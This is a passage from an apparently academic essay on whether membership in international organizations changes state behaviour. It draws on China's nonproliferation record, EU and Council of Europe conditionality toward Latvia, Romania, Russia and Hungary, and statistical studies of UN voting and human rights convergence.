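China has some defense for building reactors in Pakistan. The reactors are for electricity, which Pakistan is short of, and China says they come under IAEA safeguards. Six Chinese-built reactors now supply about 17 percent of Pakistan's electricity. More importantly, the United States had weakened the rule before China did. In 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India, which also has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. China let the exemption pass but said the same treatment should be open to others. Hibbs writes that the American deal with India changed everything for China and Pakistan.

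China may have learned from the older members that important allies get exceptions. About four years after China joined, the United States, the most powerful member, obtained an exception for India, a friendly country with a large market. A newcomer that followed the group's behavior rather than its written standard would have drawn that lesson. But the United States asked for consensus and got it, while China went ahead without asking.

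China has at least continued to claim that it obeys the rules. If it did not care about the group's approval, it would have had no reason to look for old agreements to justify its conduct. But this kind of social influence has required little of China, because it could offer that explanation without giving up any reactor projects. Chinese officials have also relied on the group's standards when that suited them, opposing India's bid for full membership partly on the ground that India has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

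Smaller sales also continued. Kan reports that in 2007 a Dalian company supplied Iran with graphite, special steel and other materials for its nuclear program, and that in 2010 the IAEA investigated a Chinese company over valves and gauges useful for enriching uranium. The company denied the story.

### Missile technology from outside the regime

China kept its missile export rules after the Missile Technology Control Regime refused it membership. *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2011), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, acknowledges that China drew on the regime's guidelines and control list when it wrote those rules. However, the Chinese rules lack the regime's strong presumption against exporting the largest missiles.

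Some companies under American sanctions began to change their procedures. By 2006 several state-owned arms firms were seeking American training in export controls, and in December 2008 the presidents of two of them signed statements promising to comply. Kan takes this as a sign that sanctions had hurt their business. The training evidently did not change what one of the two, NORINCO, was willing to do. In July 2011 it and other Chinese firms tried to sell arms worth $200 million to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite a UN embargo.

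The case of Li Fangwei, a Chinese trader also known as Karl Lee, is better evidence about the government. The United States sanctioned him or his companies fourteen times between 2004 and 2014 for supplying Iran's missile program, and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Foreign reporters contacted him, but China did not arrest him. A weak licensing system can explain why officials miss a shipment, but not why they leave a well-known supplier alone for ten years.

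American accusations have continued:

- In September 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese research institute and three Chinese firms over equipment for Pakistan's ballistic missiles, according to Arab News' *US imposes sanctions on suppliers to Pakistan's ballistic missile program* (2024).
- In April 2025 it penalized five companies based in China over chemicals for Iranian rocket fuel, as The Algemeiner's *US Targets China, Iran-Based Firms in Fresh Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported.
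- On 8 May 2026 it acted against suppliers in China and elsewhere over weapons and missile materials for Iran, and against Chinese firms that it said had provided satellite images for Iranian strikes on American forces, according to Iran Watch's *Disrupting Iran's Overseas Military Procurement Networks* (2026).

These cases show that the trade never stopped, but they are a poor measure of how much China exports, because they are accusations and their number depends on the administration in Washington. Yuan lists five rounds of sanctions against China between 1989 and 2001. Arms Control Today's *Missile Control Regime Focuses on Iran, NK* (2006) counts fifty sanctions on 25 Chinese entities over Iran alone in about five years. Chinese exports probably did not grow that fast. The Bush administration imposed penalties that its predecessor would often have waived.

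The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) never formally rejected China's application. Its members avoided the subject at their 2005 meeting, according to SpaceNews, and the United States still opposed China's entry in 2006. NTI's reference page on the regime, last updated in spring 2026, lists the application as under review.

### Comparing admission with refusal

China openly stretched the nuclear rule after joining, but nuclear and missile technologies differ too much for this to show that admission made no difference or made things worse. A power reactor costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, usually with a government loan, so every sale is visible and is plainly state policy. But missile chemicals fit into shipping containers, and a private trader can sell them. American officials have disagreed about how much Beijing knew of such deals, though the director of central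 intelligence told the Senate in 2002 that the Chinese government had condoned some of them.

Small nuclear parts are a fairer comparison for small missile parts, because similar trading companies sell both. If membership had improved enforcement, nuclear cases should have become rarer after 2004 while missile cases continued. Recent American sanctions seem to concern missiles more than nuclear goods. But Wolf told Congress in May 2004, ten days before China joined the nuclear group, that most of the sanctions imposed that April already concerned non-nuclear exports. China's nuclear record was better than its missile record before it joined, which is partly why it became a member. The missile regime likewise refused China because of what Chinese companies were already doing, so their later conduct cannot simply be attributed to exclusion.

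The United States put more pressure on China over missiles than over nuclear exports. It kept imposing sanctions over missiles but said little in public about the reactors during high-level talks with China in 2011. It had also given up some leverage by supporting China's entry into the nuclear group, as members of Congress had warned it would. It could still offer membership in the missile group as a reward, but after more than twenty years without a decision, that offer has presumably lost most of its value.

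The evidence is clearest on written rules. China adopted both control lists before either group decided whether to admit it, and has kept the missile list without being a member, so it did not need membership to write the rules or to keep them. The prospect of membership may have encouraged China to adopt the lists, as may summits, satellite launches and nuclear trade. Exclusion does not seem to have caused the backsliding that Zaborsky feared, at least in the regulations.

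Exports to Pakistan, the country China most wanted to help, continued in both fields. The Chinese government built nuclear reactors there while it was a member of the nuclear group, and Chinese suppliers reportedly sold Pakistan missile technology after the missile group refused to admit China. Any effect of membership on Chinese officials was too weak to outweigh an alliance their leaders valued.

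The Nuclear Suppliers Group could have asked for more when China most wanted to join. Its members voted to admit China before the United States had seen the Chashma contract, and what China promised about later reactors is known mainly from people who were present. A published list of exempt contracts might not have prevented the sales, but it would have made it much harder for China to claim that it had agreed to them before joining.

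## European organizations: reform before entry and entry before reform

The European Union (EU) and the Council of Europe often asked more of applicants than the Nuclear Suppliers Group asked of China. After 1989, governments across the former communist bloc wanted to join both. Each organization sometimes required an applicant to change a particular law before joining, but only advised and criticized on other laws. Scholars can therefore compare conditionality with persuasion in the same countries and years, which they cannot do with the Chinese cases.

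### Advice with and without a condition

*International Actors on the Domestic Scene* (Kelley 2004) makes this comparison for laws on ethnic minorities in Latvia, Estonia, Slovakia and Romania from 1991 to 1999. The Baltic minorities were mostly Russian speakers, and independence left about 700,000 people in Latvia and up to 400,000 in Estonia without citizenship. In Slovakia and Romania the main minority was Hungarian. A third organization, the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), also took part. Some delegates had wanted to model the ASEAN Regional Forum on the OSCE's predecessor.

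Kelley divided the four countries' records into 64 cases, each covering one issue under one government. She interviewed 76 people and judged whether each law ended up meeting the organizations' standards.

| What the organizations did | Cases | Law met the standards | Law partly met them | Law did not meet them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Persuasion or social influence only | 25 | 2 | 5 | 18 |
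| Persuasion or social influence, plus a membership condition | 19 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

Governments that received only advice and criticism did barely better than those the organizations left alone. The raw numbers slightly understate the effect of persuasion, because the organizations intervened most where domestic opposition was strongest. When Kelley controls for opposition, persuasion has a measurable effect of its own, but adding a condition has a larger one.

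Kelley counted a case as conditional only if an organization explicitly tied the law to membership. Some governments in the middle row must have suspected that their chances of joining the EU were at stake anyway. Their suspicion should have made persuasion look more effective than it was, but persuasion still looks weak.

The standards were vague. Hughes and Sasse point out that the EU had almost no law of its own on minorities and that its members' practices differed widely, so researchers cannot measure compliance the usual way, by checking whether a candidate has copied EU law. Kelley had to judge each law against international documents and the organizations' demands. Another researcher would probably code some cases differently, but hardly enough to erase the gap between 14 in 19 and 2 in 25.

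All four countries already belonged to the OSCE, and three had joined as soon as they became independent. The OSCE therefore had no membership to withhold, so its record is the study's closest test of low-bar entry, and that record is mostly poor. In 1998 the OSCE could not persuade Estonia's president to veto language requirements for election candidates, and Latvia ignored most of its advice on an education law. Some of Kelley's interviewees described politicians who were polite to the OSCE's envoy and mocked his suggestions once he had left.

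On his visits, however, the envoy was advising politicians who had to face voters on a subject that everyone cared about. Under the theory, these were bad conditions for persuasion, quite unlike those in the small working groups where Checkel saw people change their minds.

### Latvia's citizenship law

In 1991 Latvia restored citizenship only to people who had held it before 1940 and to their descendants. Everyone else faced strict requirements, including sixteen years of residence. Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, came in April 1993 with a list of recommendations. An election was approaching, and politicians paid him little attention.

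After the election, the Council of Europe made Latvia's admission depend on its citizenship law. Estonia had already joined, and Latvia did not want to fall behind. Nationalists nevertheless proposed a yearly naturalization quota so small that tens of thousands of people would have died before their turn came. The Council's parliamentarians told a Latvian delegation that this quota would keep the country out, but Latvia's parliament passed it anyway in June 1994.

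Prime Minister Valdis Birkavs then asked the president to send the law back. In late July parliament replaced the quota with a system of "windows", devised with help from European officials, that let different groups apply in turn. The Council got the change it had insisted on but little else, since elderly applicants still had to pass a language test and stateless children did not become citizens automatically.

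The Council admitted Latvia in February 1995 and lost its leverage. European officials pressed the remaining points for several years without result. Then the EU linked them to its own membership talks, and in 1998 parliament abolished the windows and opened citizenship to stateless children. "There was no other way to get a positive progress report from the EU," said Guntars Krasts, then prime minister. Voters narrowly upheld the change in a referendum that October.

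This sequence is more convincing than the totals for all 64 cases because the country and the dispute stayed the same while the condition appeared, disappeared and reappeared. The law changed only while a condition was in place.

Parliament seems to have given way because of the condition, not because years of argument had worn down the opposition. The Council made seven visits between 1991 and 1993 but none in the spring of 1994, just before parliament gave way. Politicians mostly said that Latvia needed the new law to get into Europe, and few defended it as right.

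Pressure from Moscow does not explain the timing well, because Latvia's rules were harshest while Russia still had more than 100,000 military personnel in the Baltic states. A gradual spread of democratic habits does not fit well either, because Latvia and Estonia both tried to tighten their language laws in the late 1990s.

Kelley found no reversals in any of her cases by 2004, but the reward of EU membership was then still ahead or only just secured. Latvia has since gone further on citizenship, with a 2019 law that grants it automatically to children born to the country's non-citizens from 2020 on. But Latvia has also phased out Russian as a language of instruction in state schools, so it has not become more accommodating in general. The citizenship reforms lasted long after Latvia joined the EU, although this may only be because Latvians came to see them as harmless once they were in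 force.

### Romania's promise

The Council of Europe was less strict with Romania. It admitted the country in 1993 and asked it to pass a law on national minorities as soon as possible. The Hungarian minority's party proposed a draft that December. Council officials returned in March 1994 and complained that the government had only partly kept its promises. The government made more promises, then signed a coalition agreement with three nationalist parties in January 1995. The law never passed, though several of its provisions were included in other laws after President Ion Iliescu left office.

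Latvia and Romania dealt with the Council of Europe in the same years, and both governments faced nationalist opposition. The Council made Latvia wait for membership until it reformed, but admitted Romania on the promise of later reform. Two countries are too few to support a general conclusion, but they fit the wider pattern in Kelley's data.

### Why opposition at home matters so much

Suppose 30 deputies in a parliament of 100 favor a law. If a visiting diplomat persuades another ten, it still fails by 60 votes to 40. Making the law a condition of membership can lead some of the 60 to vote for it without changing what they think of it. It also gives them an excuse to offer their voters. Liia Hanni, a member of Estonia's parliament, changed her vote on citizenship for stateless children because of the link to the EU. She recalled colleagues saying in their speeches that they were giving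 in to international pressure.

Kelley estimates that when opposition was strong, persuasion alone had a 3 percent chance of producing a law that fully met the standards. Adding a condition raised the chance to 57 percent. When opposition was weak, persuasion alone had a 74 percent chance, but that estimate is based on five or fewer cases.

The EU's membership conditions could easily have failed, because reform hurt politicians politically right away, while membership was years away and depended on hundreds of other matters. Studies of International Monetary Fund loans had found no clear link between the attached conditions and the reforms that borrowers adopted. Jacoby (2011), reviewing research on postcommunist countries, lists lengthening politicians' time horizons among the main functions of outside actors, and the prospect of joining the EU seems to have done that.

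The EU's conditions did not sway every leader. Vladimír Mečiar, Slovakia's prime minister for most of the period to 1998, kept power partly by attacking the Hungarian minority, and he refused to restore bilingual school certificates or pass a minority language law. Nationalists in his coalition also tried to make "subversive" rallies a crime, but the EU tied that bill to membership, and in February 1997 a few of the coalition's own deputies helped defeat it.

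Kelley gives persuasion some role. Whenever the organizations set a condition, they also sent advisers, who proposed workable texts and lobbied wavering deputies. She concludes that conditions gave governments a motive and that advice guided what they wrote. Because she had no cases of conditions without advice, she can only argue from the details of each case that conditions would have worked alone.

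### Officials inside European institutions

Kelley measured laws, so she could have missed officials who changed their minds but lost the vote. In a 2005 project led by Checkel, researchers looked for such officials within European institutions.

In *Security Institutions as Agents of Socialization?*, Gheciu (2005) studied how NATO taught liberal-democratic ideas about security to Czechs and Romanians. She argues that the teaching often changed how they understood their national identity and interests, as well as what they did. For this to happen, both sides had to accept their roles as teacher and student, the students had to identify with the Western community that NATO claimed to represent, and the two had to meet regularly.

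The Czech Republic and Romania also wanted to join NATO, which they did in 1999 and 2004, so in the 1990s both had a strong reason to accept its teaching. A great power is less likely to accept the role of student. China, for example, helped set the pace and wording of the ASEAN Regional Forum from the start.

Behavior after entry is therefore more informative. The Wilson Center's *Once In The Club* describes Czech military institutions that were still adjusting to democracy. The Strategy Bridge's *Against Complacency in Civil-Military Relations* (2023) reports that Romania's army stays out of politics and shows no sign of intervening, but argues that analysts are wrong to stop worrying. The most basic lesson, that soldiers stay out of politics, seems to have lasted for nearly two decades, but Romania had plenty of other reasons to follow it.

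Hooghe (2005), in *Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization*, studied the European Commission, which should be the international body most likely to shape the people who work in it. The Commission drafts EU law, hires its own staff and requires them to put Europe's interest ahead of their own country's. Hooghe surveyed 105 of its senior officials in 1996 and 93 in 2002.

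The Commission officials were more pro-European than the public or national elites, but working there explained little of this. On a seven-point scale of support for European over national authority, each year of service added 0.014 of a point, or one point in about 71 years. Growing up in a federal country such as Germany or Belgium mattered far more. With other factors held constant, officials from the most federal backgrounds scored 5.7 and those from the least federal 3.8. Officials from countries that gained money from the EU were also more pro-European.

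For the 78 officials who had joined before they turned thirty, however, each year added 0.077 of a point, so they would move up one point in about thirteen years. Hooghe found no sign that newcomers in general changed faster than veterans. The novices who change seem to be those who arrive without settled views, rather than all recent arrivals. Governments rarely appoint delegation heads that young, and they move them on before thirteen years have passed.

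Hooghe compared people with different lengths of service rather than following the same people over time. Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues (2018), in *Do International Institutions Matter?*, matched the survey answers that 165 Commission officials gave in 2008 and 2014. Most officials' views had barely changed. Those whose departments had kept the same structure shifted on average 0.16 of a point, on a five-point scale, toward wanting the Commission to lead the EU. Those whose departments had been restructured shifted by the same amount in the other direction. Neither shift was statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between them was.

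Murdoch and colleagues infer that steady membership had been shaping officials' views until the upheaval interrupted the process. They may be right, but people whose office has just been reorganized may also think less of their employer for a while. Officials were asked how powerful that employer should be, so annoyance alone could produce the same answers.

Zürn and Checkel (2005), in *Getting Socialized to Build Bridges*, conclude from the project as a whole that socialization in Europe was often weak and that domestic events mattered more. They had expected socialization to work best in Europe.

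### Russia joins before it qualifies

Russia applied to join the Council of Europe in May 1992. Legal experts examined its laws for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national parliamentarians, and reported in October 1994 that Russia did not meet the Council's standards. They found that the courts had become structurally independent but were not yet the main protection for individuals, and that officials still tended to think in authoritarian ways. Two months later Russia sent its army into the breakaway region of Chechnya. The Assembly froze the application in February 1995 and resumed considering it in September, while the conflict was still unresolved.

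On 25 January 1996 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe voted 164 to 35 to admit Russia. Hardly anyone claimed that Russia qualified. Supporters argued that it would reform faster inside the Council than in isolation, and that Russian democrats needed help quickly, since the Communists had just won a parliamentary election and might win the presidency that summer. Membership would also let nearly 150 million people take their government to the European Court of Human Rights. Opponents feared that the Council would lower its standards and give up its best means of pressure. Peter Leuprecht, the Council's deputy secretary general, resigned in 1997 in protest over the lowered standards.

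Eighteen months before that vote, the Council had been keeping Latvia out over a single law. From Russia it accepted some 25 commitments.

| Commitment | Deadline | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify the European Convention on Human Rights | One year | Ratified it in May 1998 |
| Stop executions | On entry | Carried out its last in August 1996 |
| Ratify the protocol abolishing the death penalty in peacetime | Three years | Signed it in 1997 but never ratified it |
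| Move prisons from the interior ministry to the justice ministry | As soon as possible | Did so in 1998 |
| Withdraw its army from Moldova | October 1997 | Still had troops there in 2022 |
| Settle disputes with other countries peacefully | On entry | Fought Georgia in 2008 and invaded Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 |

Russia carried out several of its domestic commitments, usually late. It did worst on commitments concerning its neighbors, where its leaders thought vital interests were at stake. China's conduct in the South China Sea shows a similar limit.

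The death penalty is the best candidate for a lasting effect. Parliament refused to abolish it, and most Russians supported it. President Boris Yeltsin stopped executions by refusing to approve them. In 1999 the Constitutional Court barred new death sentences until every region had jury trials. In 2009, when that condition was about to be met, the court extended the ban, partly because Russia had signed the protocol and so should not act against its purpose, even though it had not ratified it.

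The ban also survived Russia's departure from the Council, even though Russia no longer had a membership to protect. In 2022 the Constitutional Court's chairman, Valery Zorkin, warned that bringing back executions would send society a very bad signal. The ban remained in place despite calls to end it after the terrorist attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024.

But several former Soviet republics in Central Asia also stopped executions in the 2000s, though they were never candidates for the Council, so Russia might have stopped without joining. Belarus is some evidence that membership matters, since it was never admitted and is the only country in Europe that still executes people. But it has also had the same authoritarian president since 1994, so exclusion is only one possible reason.

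### What the court could and could not change

Anatoly Burdov fell ill after helping to clean up the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Russian courts awarded him compensation, but the authorities did not pay it. In 2002 he won the Strasbourg court's first judgment against Russia. Thousands of other Russians had the same problem, and in 2009 the court ordered a general remedy. The next year Russia passed a law that let people claim compensation when the state ignored a judgment or delayed a trial. After a series of rulings on overcrowded cells, a 2019 law let prisoners claim compensation for poor conditions.

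The court eventually delivered more than 3,000 judgments on Russia, and nearly all found at least one violation. Russia usually paid the applicants but was much less willing to investigate its own forces. In more than 200 cases from Chechnya, the court held Russia responsible for killings, disappearances or other abuses, and hardly anyone went to prison for them.

Russia's compliance got worse as the stakes rose. In 2014 the court ordered Russia to pay about €1.9 billion to former shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the government had broken up. A Russian law of December 2015 allowed the Constitutional Court to declare Strasbourg judgments unenforceable, and in January 2017 that court ruled that Russia need not pay. The Yukos award was far more expensive than the payment to Burdov, and the case touched the president's own decisions. A government that had accepted the court's authority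 as right would have found it harder to comply in one case and refuse in the other.

### Suspension, return and expulsion

Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014. In April the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights, but Russia remained a member and its citizens could still bring cases to the European Court of Human Rights. The delegation walked out, and in 2017 Russia also stopped paying its share of the budget, roughly €33 million a year.

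The Assembly restored the Russian delegation's rights in June 2019 by a margin of almost two to one, although Russia had not returned Crimea or met the Assembly's other main demands. The Assembly had meant the sanction as social influence, but Russia had responded with a material threat. Supporters argued that Russians would lose access to the European Court of Human Rights if their government left the Council, which was a real danger. The Council also badly needed Russia's money. Ukraine's delegation protested that Russia had faced no consequences, and it is hard to disagree.

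On 24 February 2022 Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Council of Europe suspended Russia the next day and expelled it on 16 March, a day after Russia announced it would leave. The European Convention on Human Rights stopped binding Russia six months later. At that point 17,450 applications against Russia were pending at the European Court of Human Rights, and Russia had not fully carried out 2,129 earlier judgments and settlements. The court still rules on events from before the cutoff, but a Russian law of June 2022 requires the authorities to ignore any judgment that took effect after 15 March 2022.

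### Failed socialization, or a court for 24 years

Membership in the Council of Europe failed to socialize Russia. Its government became less democratic from about 2000 and fought two other members. Some Russian judges and lawyers took the European Convention on Human Rights seriously and used it in court. Like China's arms control diplomats, they were sincere and had influence on technical questions, but very little on the decisions their leaders cared about most.

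Membership looks much better when judged by what it did for individuals. From 1998, Russians could bring a case to foreign judges their government did not control, and many received money and an official finding that the state had wronged them. Some domestic laws also improved for people who never brought a case to Strasbourg. All this could happen without President Vladimir Putin believing in human rights, as long as Russia thought membership was worth the burden, which it did for a surprisingly long time.

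These benefits are a good argument for having admitted Russia, but they don't support the theory that membership changes what states want, because they came from a binding treaty with a court. The ASEAN Regional Forum had no such treaty or court, so when a country joined without being persuaded, its membership brought almost no benefit to its own citizens or its neighbors'.

The Council of Europe could perhaps have secured some reform before admitting Russia. Kelley's results suggest that it should have picked one or two laws, such as abolition of the death penalty, and waited for Russia to pass them. Yeltsin wanted to join, and a specific demand might have helped him persuade parliament. But membership was worth less to Russia than to Latvia, which saw it as a step toward the EU. Russia had no realistic prospect of joining the EU, so it might well have refused and stayed outside the Council,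 as Belarus did.

### Hungary goes backward after strict entry

Reform before entry does not guarantee good conduct afterward. In 1993 the EU told candidates they needed stable democratic institutions, the rule of law and respect for minorities. Hungary, one of the front-runners, began negotiations in 1998 and joined in 2004.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution. Fidesz also reduced the powers of the Constitutional Court, put its own appointees in charge of media regulation and lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the retirement law in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. In 2019 the American organization Freedom House rated Hungary "partly free", making it the first EU member to receive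 that rating.

Hungary behaved as Checkel would expect of a state that had complied for a reward. Once it had joined, the EU could no longer withhold membership, and a government with different aims reconsidered whether to keep complying. But Latvia received the same reward and kept its citizenship reforms, so backsliding was not inevitable. Sincere belief at the start would not have been a safeguard either. Orbán began as a liberal opponent of communism and in the 1990s was a vice-president of Liberal International, a worldwide federation of liberal parties.

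The EU found it hard to punish a member. The European Parliament started proceedings in 2018 that could have ended with Hungary losing its vote, but a finding of serious and persistent breach needed the agreement of every other government, and Poland's government had promised to protect Hungary. Withholding money gave the EU more influence. In December 2022 its governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds, and the Commission held back much more. The following spring, Hungary passed reforms to strengthen its judges' independence.

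In December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion to Hungary, a day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions on its courts. Many members of the European Parliament thought the Commission had paid Orbán for his vote.

The EU could at least collect what Hungary owed. In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million for ignoring a ruling on asylum seekers, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission began to deduct the fine from the country's EU funds. The Council of Europe could not deduct the Yukos award in the same way, because it made no payments to Russia.

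## Statistical studies of whether members converge

Hungary and Latvia joined the EU on the same day and then diverged, so each suggests a different conclusion about what membership does. China's record is also hard to interpret, because researchers can't observe how it would have acted in the 1980s outside the Conference on Disarmament, and Deng's reforms, the end of the Cold War and the aftermath of Tiananmen could all have changed its conduct too. Scholars also tend to choose a country because something interesting happened there. Statistical studies cover many states, so one country's peculiarities matter less and researchers can estimate the size of the usual effect.

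Comparing members with non-members is misleading if the two groups differed from the start. Suppose that 40 of 100 states are careful and follow a rule 90 percent of the time, while the other 60 are careless and follow it 30 percent of the time. An institution admits 30 careful states and 10 careless ones. Its members then follow the rule 75 percent of the time and non-members only 40 percent, even though membership has not changed any state's behavior.

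Low-bar entry can produce the opposite error, making an institution that improved every member look harmful. Suppose the institution admits 10 careful states and 50 careless ones, and membership raises each state's compliance by 10 percentage points. Members now keep the rule 50 percent of the time and outsiders 75 percent.

States also choose whether to apply. A government that has just decided to reform may join as part of the same decision, so even researchers who compare a state with its own past can credit the institution with a change that began domestically.

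### The dispute over IMF commitments

Political scientists debated this question using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade or run several exchange rates at once. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that states that had made the promise were less likely to impose restrictions.

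Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, replied that the states that accepted the obligation already differed from those that did not. The IMF had encouraged members to remove their restrictions before accepting it. Governments may also have differed in unrecorded ways, such as how determined they were to keep trade open. Von Stein modeled the decision to accept and later conduct together, allowing unrecorded factors to affect both. In that analysis, the obligation itself had little effect on conduct.

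Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states, and that von Stein's model needed strong assumptions about unmeasured factors. When they matched states that had accepted a treaty commitment with similar states that had not, the commitment still seemed to restrain those that had accepted it. They are right that screening does not rule out a real effect. But matching adjusts only for recorded differences between states, so it does not resolve von Stein's concern about unrecorded ones. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on which assumptions a reader prefers.

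### Votes at the United Nations

In *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, Bearce and Bondanella (2007) tried to measure what states want instead of their conduct, which the IMF studies measured. They found strong support, both worldwide and within regions, for the hypothesis that pairs of states that share more organizations come to have more similar interests. Organizations with little formal structure had no effect, and the effect weakened as the gap in power between the two states grew.

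They also found that the pattern fitted slow change better than a quick response to new information. This only partly supports Johnston's argument, because Chinese officials could also have taken years to learn that the ASEAN Regional Forum was harmless.

The measure came from votes in the UN General Assembly. Researchers count a yes as 1, an abstention as 2 and a no as 3, then add up the differences between two states' votes. Suppose two states agree on 80 of 100 votes, take opposite sides on 10, and on the other 10 one abstains while the other votes yes or no. Their differences add up to 30 out of a possible 200, so their score is 1 − 2 × (30/200), or 0.7. Scores range from −1 for constant opposition to 1 for identical voting. Over 100 votes, reducing the total difference by 1 raises the score by 0.01.

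*Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (Bondanella 2009), a dissertation that extended this work, shows how large the effects are. It uses 145,888 observations from 1975 to 1991, each covering one pair of states in one year. The average score was 0.7, as in the example. The table gives the effect of a typical difference in contact five years earlier and, for comparison, the effect of a current military alliance.

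| What the two states share | Increase | Rise in score | Steps closer per 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations with ten or more internal bodies | 3 | 0.0018 | 0.2 |
| Internal bodies of all kinds | 152 | 0.0098 | 1 |
| Bodies where ministers meet | 2.5 | 0.0007 | 0.1 |
| Secretariat and technical divisions | 64 | 0.0054 | 0.5 |
| A military alliance | From none to one | 0.061 | 6 |

These effects are small. Two states that share 152 more committees and offices are one step closer on one vote in a hundred, for instance because one abstains instead of voting no. If the extra contact lasts, the effect grows to about three and a half times that size, because roughly 70 percent of each year's change in the model carries over into the next.

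Bondanella expected meetings of ministers to matter most, since ministers can change policy when they get home. Technical divisions mattered more, and the effect of ministers' meetings disappeared when both were in the same model. This agrees with Checkel's finding that people change their minds in routine working groups, but the result may also simply reflect that large, active organizations have more divisions. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence* (Taninchev 2015), by the same scholar under a later surname, develops the underlying theory that more contact gives officials more chances to persuade one another.

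Bondanella took several precautions against selection. The model compares each pair of states with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting friendship or hostility. It also accounts for trade, alliances, relative power and differences in political system. The five-year delay makes it less likely that similar votes caused the shared memberships. But five years may not be enough, because two governments that have been growing closer for fifteen years may join the same organizations partway through and go on growing closer afterwards.

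### What a vote reveals

Bondanella argues that UN votes are evidence of preferences because General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so governments can vote as they like. The votes also cover many subjects and nearly every state. But governments sometimes vote a certain way to get foreign aid, and many vote in blocs. The agenda also changes, so two states can seem to converge only because the Assembly has stopped voting on the issues that divided them.

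Bloc voting is the biggest problem for studies of the organizations that should socialize their members best. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2021), in *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?*, interviewed twelve diplomats from EU countries' missions and the EU's own delegation in New York. EU members meet every morning during Assembly sessions to agree on how to vote. When Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, the others lobbied it to vote with them. This lobbying is social influence, but a dataset of votes would record any resulting change in Cyprus's vote as a change in what Cyprus wanted.

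Bondanella dropped the pairs that always or never voted together, and the main result held. Comparing each pair with itself over time also removes the effect of a bloc that both states belonged to throughout. Neither step does much to account for a state that joins a bloc partway through and starts voting with it.

### Speeches instead of votes

Chelotti and his colleagues used the speeches that governments give each September in the UN's General Debate, which EU members do not coordinate. A German diplomat called them "the most sovereign thing" a country does at the UN. A computer program scored each speech by whether its vocabulary was closer to the EU's speech or to Russia's, then repeated the comparison with the United States in place of Russia. The data cover 162 countries from 1971 to 2014.

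This study handles selection better than the earlier ones because it separates the stages of joining. The largest shift in governments' speeches toward the EU's position came with membership. If governments were only imitating the EU to get in, their speeches should have moved toward its position while they were applicants and drifted back once they were members. On the EU–Russia scale, applying raised a country's score by 0.13, becoming an official candidate by 0.10 and being a member by 0.22. For comparison, the model's typical error in predicting a score was 0.43. After joining, members kept moving away from Russia, while their position between the EU and the United States showed no clear further change.

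Chelotti and colleagues' comparison between stages is weaker than they suggest, because the gap between 0.22 and 0.13 is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. The lack of any drift back is better evidence, because the desire to join does not easily explain it. The countries that joined in 2004 also did not routinely follow EU positions at first. In 1995 the Central and East European applicants backed only about a quarter of the EU foreign policy declarations they were invited to support.

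Still, diplomats who attend EU meetings every week will pick up the EU's vocabulary whatever they believe, so counting words cannot distinguish persuasion from mimicry. The speeches also concern foreign policy, so they would not reflect what Hungary did to its courts. And because the EU demands a great deal before entry, the study shows how states behave after strict admission, not after low-bar entry.

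### Human rights and the company states keep

Greenhill's 2010 article *The Company You Keep* examined whether a state's human rights record at home moved toward the average record of the states it shared organizations with. Greenhill measured these records with a published index of killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The study covered 137 countries between 1982 and 2000, according to The Journalist's Resource.

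*Norm Transmission in International Organizations* (Greenhill 2012) describes convergence in members' human rights practices as strong even when the organizations most directly concerned with human rights are excluded. Greenhill's 2015 book, *Transmitting Rights*, makes the same argument about organizations with no obvious connection to human rights. Looking at such organizations helps rule out other explanations, since a government that plans to stop torturing prisoners is unlikely to join a fisheries body for that reason, and the fisheries body is unlikely to demand that it stop.

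Low-bar entry does not remove selection altogether. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) studied all international organizations from 1925 to 2010 and found that democracies increasingly clustered with democracies, and autocracies with autocracies. A main reason was that states joined organizations whose members had the same kind of government, even after accounting for trade, geography and security ties. A country that becomes a democracy may therefore stop jailing its critics and join organizations with more democratic members at about the same time, without either change causing the other.

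Greenhill's measure can also capture harmful influence. If a state's conduct follows that of its fellow members, it should improve when their records are better than its own and worsen when they are worse. China may have learned something like this in the Nuclear Suppliers Group when the United States obtained an exemption for India. Admitting many states with poor records also lowers the average conduct that every other member is exposed to, so the older members may get worse, in addition to the new ones improving less than hoped.

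Studies of democracy give mixed evidence on the effects of membership. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006), found that between 1965 and 2000 states tended to join organizations after they had begun to democratize, which is a selection effect. But democratizing states were less likely to slide back if they entered a relatively democratic organization, so membership may have helped to preserve a change it had not caused.

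Meyerrose is more pessimistic in the book manuscript *Policy delegation and democratic backsliding*, which links backsliding to the growing amount of policy that governments handed to international organizations at the end of the twentieth century. Parties and parliaments may weaken because they have less left to decide, so this harm could occur even if states don't copy bad neighbors.

### Who gets in

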